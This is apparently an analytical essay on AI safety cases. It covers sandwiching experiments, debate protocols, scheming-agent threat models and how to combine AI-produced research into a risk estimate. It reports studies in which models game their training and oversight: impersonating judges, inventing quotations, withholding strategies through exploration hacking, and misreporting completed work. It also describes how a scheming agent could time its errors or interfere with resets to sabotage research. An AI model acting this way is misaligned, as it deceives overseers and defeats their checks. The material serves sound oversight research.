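Suppose an automated research loop produces a new sandwiching protocol, and non-experts who use it get 80% of two-option questions right, compared with 60% without it. People drew the questions at random from a fixed collection, and the loop had no access to them. With 200 independent answers in each condition, the developer can claim that the protocol raises accuracy by about 20 points (between 11 and 29, at 95% confidence) for judges like these, working with this model on questions from this collection.

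Whether the protocol helps people *oversee* the model depends on what happens when the model is wrong. If the model alone is right 75% of the time, the same 80% could come from results like these:

| | Model right (150 questions) | Model wrong (50 questions) | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Judges with the protocol | 95% | 35% | 80% |

The protocol has made the judges more accurate overall but worse at catching the model's mistakes. If a different model were wrong half the time and the judges reacted the same way, their accuracy would fall to 65%. The developer could claim that the protocol helps people get answers from a mostly reliable model, but that claim would be a poor basis for a safety case.

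If the judges instead reached 80% in both columns, the developer could claim that they catch four in five of this model's mistakes. The developer would need a test with a model trained to mislead to extend that claim to deliberate deception, and support for all four assumptions to extend it to a system that surpasses experts.

The claim becomes much weaker if the loop also chose the questions. Suppose the protocol raises accuracy to 90% on half of the collection and lowers it to 30% on the other half, making no difference on average. A loop that took five-sixths of its questions from the first half would report 80%. Every answer in the answer key could be correct and every judge honest, and new judges would get the same score on the same questions. The agent might have dropped the difficult questions because they looked ambiguous, without intending to cheat.

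The developer could then claim only that the protocol works on the questions the loop selected. To support a broader claim, people would have to define the range of questions, draw a new sample from it themselves, and test the unchanged protocol on that sample. They should also look at the questions the loop discarded, because those may show where the protocol fails.

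## Debate: a safety case sketched from theory

Sandwiching cannot test work that no expert can mark. In their 2025 sketch, Buhl and colleagues try to argue that an AI system is safe even when experts cannot mark its work, and their main evidence is theory about debate as a game. If honesty is the winning strategy in debate, a system that has learned to play well should mostly be honest, which in the sketch means giving correct answers.

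### A research agent in an offline data centre

Buhl and colleagues imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research. The company runs two copies, one of which is an agent in an offline data centre. Developers send the agent a question, such as how a computer-using assistant should decide what to keep in its cache. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and may use the data centre freely. In that time it does work that would take a person one to two weeks and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre, which makes it harder for the agent to carry a plan from one question to the next.

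The other copy answers questions and helps developers choose and design experiments, but it cannot run code. Developers log and monitor its conversations. Both copies handle only questions that involve no value judgements, because Buhl and colleagues expect people to be less biased about such questions.

The sketch focuses on the risk that the agent sabotages research, for instance by faking data. Before anyone relies on a paper, the company trains a checker version of the model to debate whether the paper contains false claims. The company accepts the paper only if it passes all of several debates. If each debate caught a false paper 70% of the time and the debates were independent, five of them would let through 0.24% of false papers (0.3⁵). They would also reject 23% of sound papers if each debate wrongly rejected 5% (1 − 0.95⁵). But the debates share a model and a judge, so if one debate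 misses a flaw, the other four may well miss it too.

The argument that the agent is safe has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment stops this error rate from drifting upwards.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

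The question-answering copy needs a separate argument, because it could do harm by persuading or misleading the researchers. The company would also have to show that the two copies cannot conspire.

The first two claims rest on three assumptions that are still unmet: the debaters try good strategies instead of withholding them, no debater can win with an argument whose flaw cannot be found, and the judges are sound.

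### Claim 1: training has reached an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a state in which neither debater could do better by changing its strategy. The developer has to show that an equilibrium exists for models with realistic computing power, that training has converged, and that it has converged to this equilibrium. A proof can establish the first point. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence for the last, because the efficient algorithms that can solve similar games require all the strategies to fit in a table, which is not possible for a language model.

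Developers can at least test whether training has settled. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes such a test on a Gemini model trained to debate maths problems. The model played both a generator, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong, while a weaker Gemini model judged. The researchers saved copies of the model during training and made generators debate critics from slightly earlier or later. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the generator for about the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling between strategies.

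A developer could use this test in a safety case, but a plateau does not prove that better play is impossible. When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with correct labels, it learned to classify solutions accurately, so it had abilities that debate training had not brought out. It learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report a worse outcome from training small language models in prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind. The models settled into strategies that exploited the opponent's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty at equilibrium without training reaching that equilibrium. This is only weak evidence about frontier systems, because the models had about a billion parameters and trained for at most 100 iterations. Guan and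 Hou also rewarded one debater for accurate probabilities, while the original protocol gives that debater the negative of the other's reward. Even so, a developer cannot use the proof that an equilibrium exists as evidence that training will reach it.

A model might also stop improving because of exploration hacking, which means avoiding strategies that training would reinforce. For example, a debater might never use a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Training could then never reward that counterargument, and the model's results would level off just as they would at a real equilibrium.

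*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models fine-tuned to withhold exploration can resist reinforcement learning. In these simple cases, monitors could detect the resistance and training on example answers reversed it. In a milder test, Kenton and colleagues told the debaters to mislead the judge. The generator soon ignored the instruction and became about as accurate as usual, but a learned goal may be much harder to override than a prompt.

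The sketch therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the model is not giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. Nobody knows how to get one, but Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward does not fall much, it probably was not withholding better strategies. They also suggest sampling many answers from a trusted model and using the best one to estimate how much reward exploration should find.

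Buhl and colleagues think this is easier than proving that a model is not scheming, because developers can compare its behaviour with a clear objective. That seems right, but the comparison helps only if the objective rewards correct answers.

### Claim 2: good play means mostly correct answers

Developers need debate because they cannot check most of the agent's answers against the truth. Buhl and colleagues instead compare the debate with an imaginary process that follows every possible argument and counterargument to the end and asks a judge about each final claim. With ten subclaims at each step and five steps, the judge would have to rule on 100,000 claims. A real debate follows only one path, but strong debaters choose their path by anticipating what would happen on the others.

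The developer then has to show that the debate gives nearly the same answers as the full process, and that those answers are true. The full process could be wrong even with careful judges. For example, a debater might use a word in different senses in two subclaims, so that each subclaim could be true but the conclusion would not follow. Judges who saw only the final claims might not notice. Some protocols use cross-examination to catch such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate does not. There may also be truths that nobody can support with a step-by-step argument, because people or models recognise them only from long experience.

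### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters may know that something is wrong, but neither can find the mistake. In the standard example, a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. If the number is the product of two different primes, exactly one of these ten claims is false. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but to identify the false claim they would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. Under older rules, the honest debater had to identify the false claim and would usually lose.

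*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the honest debater an easier task. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to debate further and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward proportional to the error. The protocol measures this error by comparing the estimator's probability with a human judgement in the last round and with the estimator's own later estimates in earlier rounds.

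In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimator is wrong by only 0.1. If the prover divides that subclaim's range into ten and repeats this, the error falls to about 0.01. The prover earns very little because it cannot locate the flaw either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this in general, on average over many questions, without using vastly more computation than the prover. But their upper bound on the extra computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten. A real estimator might need much less computation, but the proof does not guarantee it.

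### What the stability condition costs

An honest prover can also lose if small errors in many of the estimator's probabilities change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug. If 66 of 99 studies support it, 17 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is about 4. If only 50 support it, one mistake is enough, and ρ is 50. This difference grows with each step of the debate. With three steps, training would need roughly 64 debates (4³) to get a useful signal if ρ is 4, but 125,000 if ρ is 50.

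If the prover cannot find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even when the claim is true. Buhl and colleagues say this makes debate less useful but not unsafe, because the protocol returns no answer. I think that depends on what the company does next. If the agent cannot win a debate about whether a new training method is dangerous, the company must not treat the missing answer as permission to use the method.

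Many safety arguments may have this problem. If a mistake in any one of an argument's 20 steps overturns the conclusion, ρ is 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical proofs, which often depend on every step. Alignment arguments may also depend on every step, but computers cannot check most of them.

The theorem's conditions are also strict. Under them, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at equilibrium, so 95% accuracy requires an ε of 1%. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of three, the prover must know the answers to its subclaims on all but one in 25,600 questions (0.01 ÷ 4⁴), and its arguments must be stable equally often. The debaters' strategies must also be within about 0.00004 of the best possible payoff, on a scale from −1 to 1. Measuring payoffs that precisely could take hundreds of millions of debates. The real requirements may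 be looser, but a safety case that relies on the theorem must meet its conditions.

An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the co-authors found the error and corrected the definition. A safety case that had relied on that preprint would have needed a new argument for claim 2.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problems. The first debater says whether each subclaim is true. The second can win by showing that the conclusion depends too much on small errors, or can choose a subclaim to debate further.

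In the drug example, suppose the first debater falsely claims that 66 of 99 studies support the drug, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of those 66 claims of support must be false, so the second debater has about a one in four chance of picking a false one at random. With three steps like this, it would catch the lie in about one debate in 64. Around 290 debates would give it a 99% chance of catching the lie at least once.

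This protocol has two advantages for a safety case. Its guarantee applies to each question, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate applies only on average. It also makes honest play the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, so training should be easier.

The new protocol still requires stability. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if its only access to human judges is through their answers to questions. Further progress would require assumptions about how people make judgements.

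### Whether the judges are right

Both protocols assume that the judge's final answers are correct. Training would need far more judgements than people could make, so the sketch uses an AI model to imitate human judges. The developer has to show that people do not make serious systematic mistakes and that the model imitates them accurately. Nobody knows how many systematic mistakes would be acceptable.

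Buhl and colleagues suggest holding trial debates on questions with known answers, although the results may not apply to other subjects. In the study by Carro and colleagues, human judges were still often wrong after debates. But they judged whole debates, whereas judges in the sketch rule only on the small claims at the end, so the sketch needs experiments on those claims.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether debate can make a weak AI judge's training labels more accurate. The researchers used programming and logic problems, whose answers they could check automatically. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. For three of five pairs of models, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points compared with when the judge heard only from the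 proposer. For the other two pairs, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, and neither was statistically significant.

In the three successful pairs, the judge approved wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. This reduction is especially useful for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

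Kenton and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on the judge's decisions. Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the generator trained on correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on correct answers.

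The two-point improvement is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak for longer. That may matter more in practice, because a developer without the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

However, debate did not make the critic honest. Without a word limit, critics won almost every debate by writing long objections that impressed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. With a weaker judge, critics often invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe work by Wells and others in which the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to make false objections.

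This is a problem for the sketch because the agent learns to play both roles. Its answers as a generator may improve while it learns to bluff as a critic, and the bluffing could carry over to its research. A safety case would need to include a test for this.

### Claim 3: further training keeps the error rate down

A model may behave differently after training because it receives different questions, or because it was only pretending to be honest. Buhl and colleagues propose to continue training it during deployment. The developer would hold debates about every answer and action and regularly update the model with the same reward as in training. The developer would have to show that the updates are frequent enough, that they reach every copy, and that the agent cannot switch them off.

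More training helps only if the reward remains reliable. Without a critic, the generator in Kenton and colleagues' experiment became less accurate as training continued. Debate delayed this problem, but the judge became unreliable sooner when the researchers limited its ability to reason. A company should therefore keep testing its judge on new questions with known answers and stop using the agent if the judge's accuracy falls.

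### Claim 4: the setting can tolerate some errors

The sketch applies only to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions cannot do much damage. To check that a setting qualifies, the developer multiplies the largest possible loss from one decision by the number of decisions the agent makes before the next update. The result must be small compared with the total value at stake.

For example, an agent might work on a project worth $10 million, where one bad decision can waste at most $200 of computing time. If developers update the agent every 500 decisions, it can lose at most $100,000 between updates, or 1% of the project's value. If they update it every 50,000 decisions, it could lose the full $10 million. If a single decision could leak the company's model weights, even updating after every decision might be too late.

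Frequent updates do not remove the errors that debate fails to catch. At a 1% error rate, 100,000 decisions would include about 1,000 errors, which could cost up to $200,000. Buhl and colleagues include these errors in their estimate of total loss.

They are more worried about errors that work together. They assume that every remaining error could be part of a deliberate plan, and ask how many bad actions the agent would need to produce a false paper that passes all the checks. The developer then has to show that the agent cannot take that many bad actions in one run.

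Suppose each run has 2,000 actions, the error rate is 0.5%, and sabotage requires 40 bad actions. An average run would contain ten errors. If errors were independent, the chance of 40 in one run would be less than one in a trillion. But a scheming agent could choose when to make its errors. Over 1,000 runs, the same error rate allows 10,000 errors, so the agent could sabotage 250 runs and behave perfectly in the other 750.

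*UK AISI's Alignment Team* also warns that a sufficiently advanced model might control where its errors occur. The safety case therefore needs to limit errors in each run as well as on average. Li and colleagues' protocol could help because its guarantee applies to every question. If the agent reached the equilibrium, it could make undetected errors mainly where the judges were wrong.

Resetting the data centre should stop the agent from coordinating its actions across runs, but the agent might find a way to interfere with the reset, and copies of the same model might make matching decisions without communicating. The further training in claim 3 may also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to succeed. The company would have to revise its estimate as the agent improves.

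Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous systems will probably not work in low-stakes settings. They hope that earlier systems, restricted to such settings, could do useful alignment research before companies build more dangerous ones.

### When a research loop changes the method

Pfau, who co-wrote the sketch, hopes that this approach will be useful for more than debate. An automated research loop is a practical test of that, because its agents may change the reward rule, the judge or the training algorithm while looking for a better score. The table shows how much of the original safety case would remain after each change.

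| Claim | New reward rule | New judge | New training algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Equilibrium reached | Argue afresh | Repeat the tests | Argue afresh |
| 2. Few errors at equilibrium | Argue afresh | Keep the proof, but test the judge | Keep, if it seeks the same kind of equilibrium |
| 3. No drift in deployment | Repeat the tests | Repeat the tests | Argue afresh if also used in deployment |
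| 4. Errors tolerable | Update the error rate and test the paper checker | Update the error rate and test the paper checker | Update the error rate and the agent's abilities |

A new reward rule usually has the largest effect, because it changes which strategies win. For example, an agent might find that penalising critiques longer than 100 words improves accuracy. The original proof may no longer apply, because an honest critic might need 200 words to explain a mistake. The developer must then show again that good play leads to correct answers and that training finds the new equilibrium.

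Some changes to the reward are harmless. Kenton and colleagues gave the critic one minus the generator's reward rather than its negative. This adds one to the critic's reward for every outcome, so the best strategies stay the same. A short proof of this would be enough to keep claim 2.

If the loop changes only the judge, the proof about the game still applies, because it assumes the judge answers correctly. But the developer has to show that the new judge is accurate enough. Evidence about the old judge is not enough, because debate helped some pairs of models and not others in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. For each new judge the loop proposes, the developer could test whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

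The developer must also repeat the tests for claims 1 and 3. Debaters that learned to persuade the old judge may no longer be close to an equilibrium, and the new judge may be easier to exploit during further training. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, giving the generator a second turn nearly restored the accuracy they got with the stronger judge. But adding a turn changes the game's rules, so the developer would also have to reconsider the proof.

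A new training algorithm has little effect on claim 2, which concerns the result of good play, not how the model learned to play. The exception is prover-estimator debate, whose proof assumes that the prover chooses a strategy first and the estimator responds to it. An algorithm that trains both at once may reach a different kind of equilibrium. This is less of a problem for the protocol by Li and colleagues, because honest play is best whatever the other debater does. A company that expects its agents to keep changing the algorithm therefore has a good reason to choose that protocol, even if both score the same.

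Claim 4 is the easiest to reuse because the offline data centre, the resets and the list of possible harms do not depend on how the company trained the agent. The company would still have to update the error rate and check whether a more capable agent could do more damage with fewer errors. It would also have to retest the paper checker if the change affected its debates.

A company could therefore let its agents change the training algorithm but not the reward rule. It would have to repeat the convergence and exploration tests for each new algorithm, but it could still use the proof that honest play wins.

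## Combining many AI-produced results into one risk estimate

A company that trains a model with a new debate protocol will have convergence tests, judge tests and audits to weigh, and an automated research loop could add dozens more studies of the same model. Someone has to combine all these results into an overall safety assessment, a single estimate of how likely the model is to be scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if the agents that did the research are not scheming.

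Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents supplies evidence about the next. People first confirm that the initial agent is not scheming. That agent studies its successor, the successor studies the agent after that, and people hand over more of the work each time. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that an early agent sabotages the research, and the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case developers at least know that they have failed, whereas the paper is about developers who fail but believe they have succeeded.

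### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues borrow a distinction from Leike between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, while a fuzzy task does not. People may still judge fuzzy tasks well. For example, nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they would struggle to define a bus. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so a second person is likely to make the same mistake as the first.

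Some research tasks depend on judgement, such as deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a more capable model, combining the results of many studies, or assessing whether a body of research is broad enough. Work that looks routine also involves smaller judgement calls. For example, an agent that automates red-teaming has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build each scenario and how to interpret the transcript.

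Other sciences also have tasks that are hard to supervise, but they make progress because later experiments expose earlier mistakes. This works better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. In alignment, developers might discover that an assessment was over-optimistic when a misaligned model does serious harm after release. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think that developers cannot rely on later corrections and need agents that judge these questions well the first time.

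An assessment can be wrong because a single study reached a false conclusion, for example that training which removed deception from a small model will also remove it from a large one. It can also be wrong even if every study is correct, with its uncertainty properly stated, because whoever combines the studies treats related uncertainties as independent.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

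AI agents can make errors that reviewers tend to miss or that no person would think to look for, and agents with the same training can all make the same error. Bowkis and colleagues give two more reasons to expect trouble. First, future alignment methods may depend on arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because they use entirely new concepts. Second, agents produce far more research than people do, which puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly and creates more possible links between studies. Ten studies form 45 pairs, and a thousand form almost 500,000.

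Checking every pair of studies for dependence would not be enough, because a group of studies can be dependent even when every pair in it is independent. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely: studies A, B and C are all wrong, only A is wrong, only B is wrong, or only C is wrong. Each study is wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if they were independent. But all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent studies would be.

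The links can also change suddenly. Many studies might depend on a model being unable to do gradient hacking, which means influencing its own training so that its goals survive. If the next model learns to do it, all of those studies fail together.

### Ten favourable studies

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each contain evidence that the next agent is not scheming but all assume the same theory of how such agents behave. They give no numbers, so the ones below are only an illustration.

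Suppose each study has a 0.9 probability of a favourable result if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is scheming, and that safety and scheming were equally likely beforehand. A favourable result is then three times as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely from a safe model, and the risk of scheming falls from 50% to about 1 in 59,000.

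Now add a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case each study comes out favourable with probability 0.9 whether or not the model is scheming. For a scheming model, the probability that the assumption is true and all ten studies come out favourable by luck is 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 5 in a million. The probability that the assumption is false and all ten come out favourable is 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5%. A safe model gets ten favourable results with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, whether or not the assumption is true. The risk of scheming is therefore 0.035 ÷ (0.035 + 0.35), or about 9%.

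The table shows what happens with fewer or more studies, all favourable. The last column covers the harsher case where a false assumption *guarantees* a favourable result.

| Studies | Independent | Shared assumption; if false, each study is 90% likely to be favourable | Shared assumption; if false, each study is certain to be favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 1 in 28 | 12% | 14% |
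| 5 | 1 in 244 | 9.4% | 14% |
| 10 | 1 in 59,000 | 9.1% | 19% |
| 20 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 9.1% | 32% |

More studies of the same kind cannot reduce the risk below 9.1% because they only make a scheming model less likely to pass by luck. By the fifth study, luck hardly matters. If the assumption is false, a scheming model passes each further study as often as a safe one, so the results can't be used to tell them apart. The lower limit on the risk is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or in general c ÷ (1 + c), where c is the chance that the assumption is false. To bring the risk down to 0.1%, the developer would have to be about 99.9% sure of the assumption.

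In the last column, additional favourable results eventually raise the estimated risk. Even a safe model should fail about one study in ten, so twenty favourable results in a row suggest that the studies cannot produce an unfavourable one. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated this effect for police identity parades in *Too good to be true*. If there is a 1% chance that the parade is biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of his guilt from 50% to 95%. They also note that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to condemn him.

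A mixed result can therefore be more reassuring than a perfect one. In the harsher version, a false shared assumption makes an unfavourable result impossible, so a single unfavourable study would prove the assumption true. Nine favourable results out of ten would then put the risk at about 1 in 2,800, compared with 19% for ten out of ten. In the milder version, where unfavourable results remain possible, nine out of ten leaves the risk at 9%.

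### How similar AI systems' mistakes are

The 10% in the example is a guess, but there is some evidence that different AI systems make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate overall or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, a company that has its newest model check the work of another strong model will gain less from the check.

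Getting a second estimate from another company's model may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. These correlations probably overstate the models' shared bias, because an unlikely outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The study also tested only models from the GPT-4o era.

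The best evidence on automated alignment research itself comes from the 1,601 methods in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents mostly settled on one kind of training for each fault. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it on comparisons between better and worse answers. Successes by many methods of one kind are not independent confirmations that this kind of training makes a model safe.

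However, Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature, which human researchers also read. None of this work compares AI systems with people, so it supports the claim that AI errors are correlated, but not that they are more correlated than human errors.

### What AI-written research looks like

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do research that has no score to optimise. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each one to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credit and computing time for experiments. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

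The agents did all the engineering without help, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. In five cases a subagent misrepresented its results, but the main agent noticed every time. The papers failed mainly because of poor judgement, the kind of failure Bowkis and colleagues expect from agents that are not scheming.

Some of the mistakes were in combining evidence. One agent was looking for signals inside a model that would show when new data differed from the model's training data. After a few hand-designed signals failed, it concluded that no such signal could help, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Each failed experiment may have been sound, but together they did not support that conclusion. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the several AI reviewers they could consult.

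The AI reviews had identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims, and never went back to look for a better approach. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The papers are good evidence that AI research can be thorough and still reach poor conclusions, but they do not show that experts would miss those errors, because the reviewers caught them. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, however, and a company assessing a new alignment method may not have anyone with that experience.

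In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test. Ten scientists proposed follow-ups to 15 of their papers, mostly in physics, chemistry and computing, and set the conditions a successful follow-up had to meet. Nine AI agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, which a single fault was enough to fail. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done.

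A check can share the flaw it is supposed to find. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a program that used the same schedule to check whether every experiment had run. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete. The agent relied on this result in later reviews, and rerunning the check would have given the same answer every time.

GPT-6 Astra was the grader in this study and also the agent with the best results, passing the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. It may have been lenient towards mistakes that it tends to make itself. The finding that no paper met the conditions is more reliable, because leniency would have made papers more likely to meet them.

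AI-written papers may also look better than they are. In *ScientistOne* (2026), an automated reviewer gave papers from several AI research systems their highest marks for clarity and their lowest for soundness. But the reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study did not find the papers they read clear at all, so this pattern may depend on the system or the reviewer.

A correct result can also come with a false explanation. *Position* (2026) reports that three of five agents given open-ended tasks gave physically incorrect explanations of why their choices worked. This matters for a safety case because the explanation is often the only reason to expect a result to hold for a more capable model.

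### The reply from benchmarks

Chen and colleagues offer their reliance on benchmarks chosen in advance as a reply to Bowkis and colleagues, whose concern is flawed human judgement.

In the ten-study example, this amounts to making each study more accurate. Suppose a scheming model now gets a favourable result only 1% of the time, instead of 30%, when the shared assumption is true. After ten favourable studies, the risk is still 9.1%. Better benchmarks reduce the chance that a scheming model passes all ten studies by luck, but that chance was already negligible, and the shared assumption is still as likely to be false. That assumption could be that a model behaves on benchmarks as it would with a real opportunity to do harm.

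Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations are only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment and that their results may not extend to research without clear scores. Their reply therefore works for the claims they make, such as that a method reduces sycophancy on a particular set of tests, which don't require combining ten uncertain studies. The difficulty starts when someone concludes from ten such fixes that the model is aligned.

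### The reply from many imperfect checks

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way to align early AI systems whose abilities roughly match a human expert's. It compares safety checks to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model and audit it with many methods at once, including interpretability and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once the model passes, they release it gradually and keep monitoring it.

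The proposal largely does without principled, highly confident arguments for safety. Instead, it combines about half a dozen largely independent checks, which together should catch any dangerous misalignment even if no single check is reliable. If each of six checks misses a scheming model 30% of the time and their misses are independent, only about 1 scheming model in 1,400 gets past all six (0.3⁶). But if one scheming model in ten is of a kind that all the checks miss, about one in ten gets through.

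Repeated correction makes the shared blind spot more serious. Suppose the training method does not work, so every retrained model is still scheming. The chance that one of seven attempts passes is about 0.5% if the checks are independent, but about 52% with the shared blind spot. The developers would stop retraining once a model passed.

Anthropic acknowledges in its proposal that each round of retraining selects slightly for models that evade the checks. With a full set of excellent checks, developers might be able to repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three checks, a handful of repetitions could be too many.

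The proposal therefore depends on the checks failing separately. Anthropic reports two findings that support it: several different methods revealed hidden facts about a model in an auditing experiment, and thorough testing could have caught essentially every natural case of misalignment Anthropic had seen. The experiment is the better evidence, because a misaligned model that every test missed would not be among the known cases unless its later behavior revealed the misalignment.

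Anthropic also suggests testing for the shared blind spot directly by having a red team that knows all the checks try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. If such a team would find an existing blind spot 70% of the time, its failure to find one would reduce the chance of a blind spot from 10% to about 3%. Anthropic is more cautious and calls such a failure only indirect evidence of safety, because there are so many possible misaligned models.

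A broader version of this reply is that developers can make some mistakes without disaster. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks progress has been too smooth and new models are too expensive for one model to suddenly gain a decisive advantage. Leike also expects safeguards to improve step by step along with the models.

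The disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is partly about how much harm a wrong assessment would do. A 9% risk might be acceptable if developers could notice and undo whatever the model did, and they would learn which assumption was false, but if the model could do permanent damage, they would learn this too late. Leike himself says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman, so past corrections are weak evidence about the systems that most worry Bowkis and colleagues.

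### Mapping what the studies share

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian networks from safety-case research, where Bloomfield and Rushby proposed them in 2020. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose nodes are uncertain claims and whose arrows show which claims affect which others. The ten-study example needs one node for whether the model is scheming, one for whether the assumption is true and one for each study, with arrows from the first two nodes to every study. Once somebody fills in the probabilities, the network repeats the calculation above and gives 9%.

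The network would stop a developer from reporting a risk of 1 in 59,000 by accident. It would not provide a way to estimate the 10% chance that the assumption is false, and the risk depends almost entirely on that number. The risk is about 3% if that chance is 3%, and 23% if it is 30%. Larger networks also need many more estimates. A study that depends on five yes-or-no assumptions and on whether the model is scheming needs 64 separate probabilities.

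A network also leaves out any dependency that nobody has thought of. A developer could add a node for "all these studies are misleading for some unknown reason" and give it a probability such as 2%. That number would also be a guess, but leaving the node out is equivalent to setting the probability to zero.

Existing scalable oversight methods do not solve this problem either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, whereas the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that affect one another.

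### Condensing the research

People would notice shared assumptions more easily if they had less to read. A company could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

Bowkis and colleagues propose "compactification" instead. An agent periodically runs a few new studies meant to capture everything the larger body of research has found. A second agent reads only the new studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original ones, and better predictions result in a higher score.

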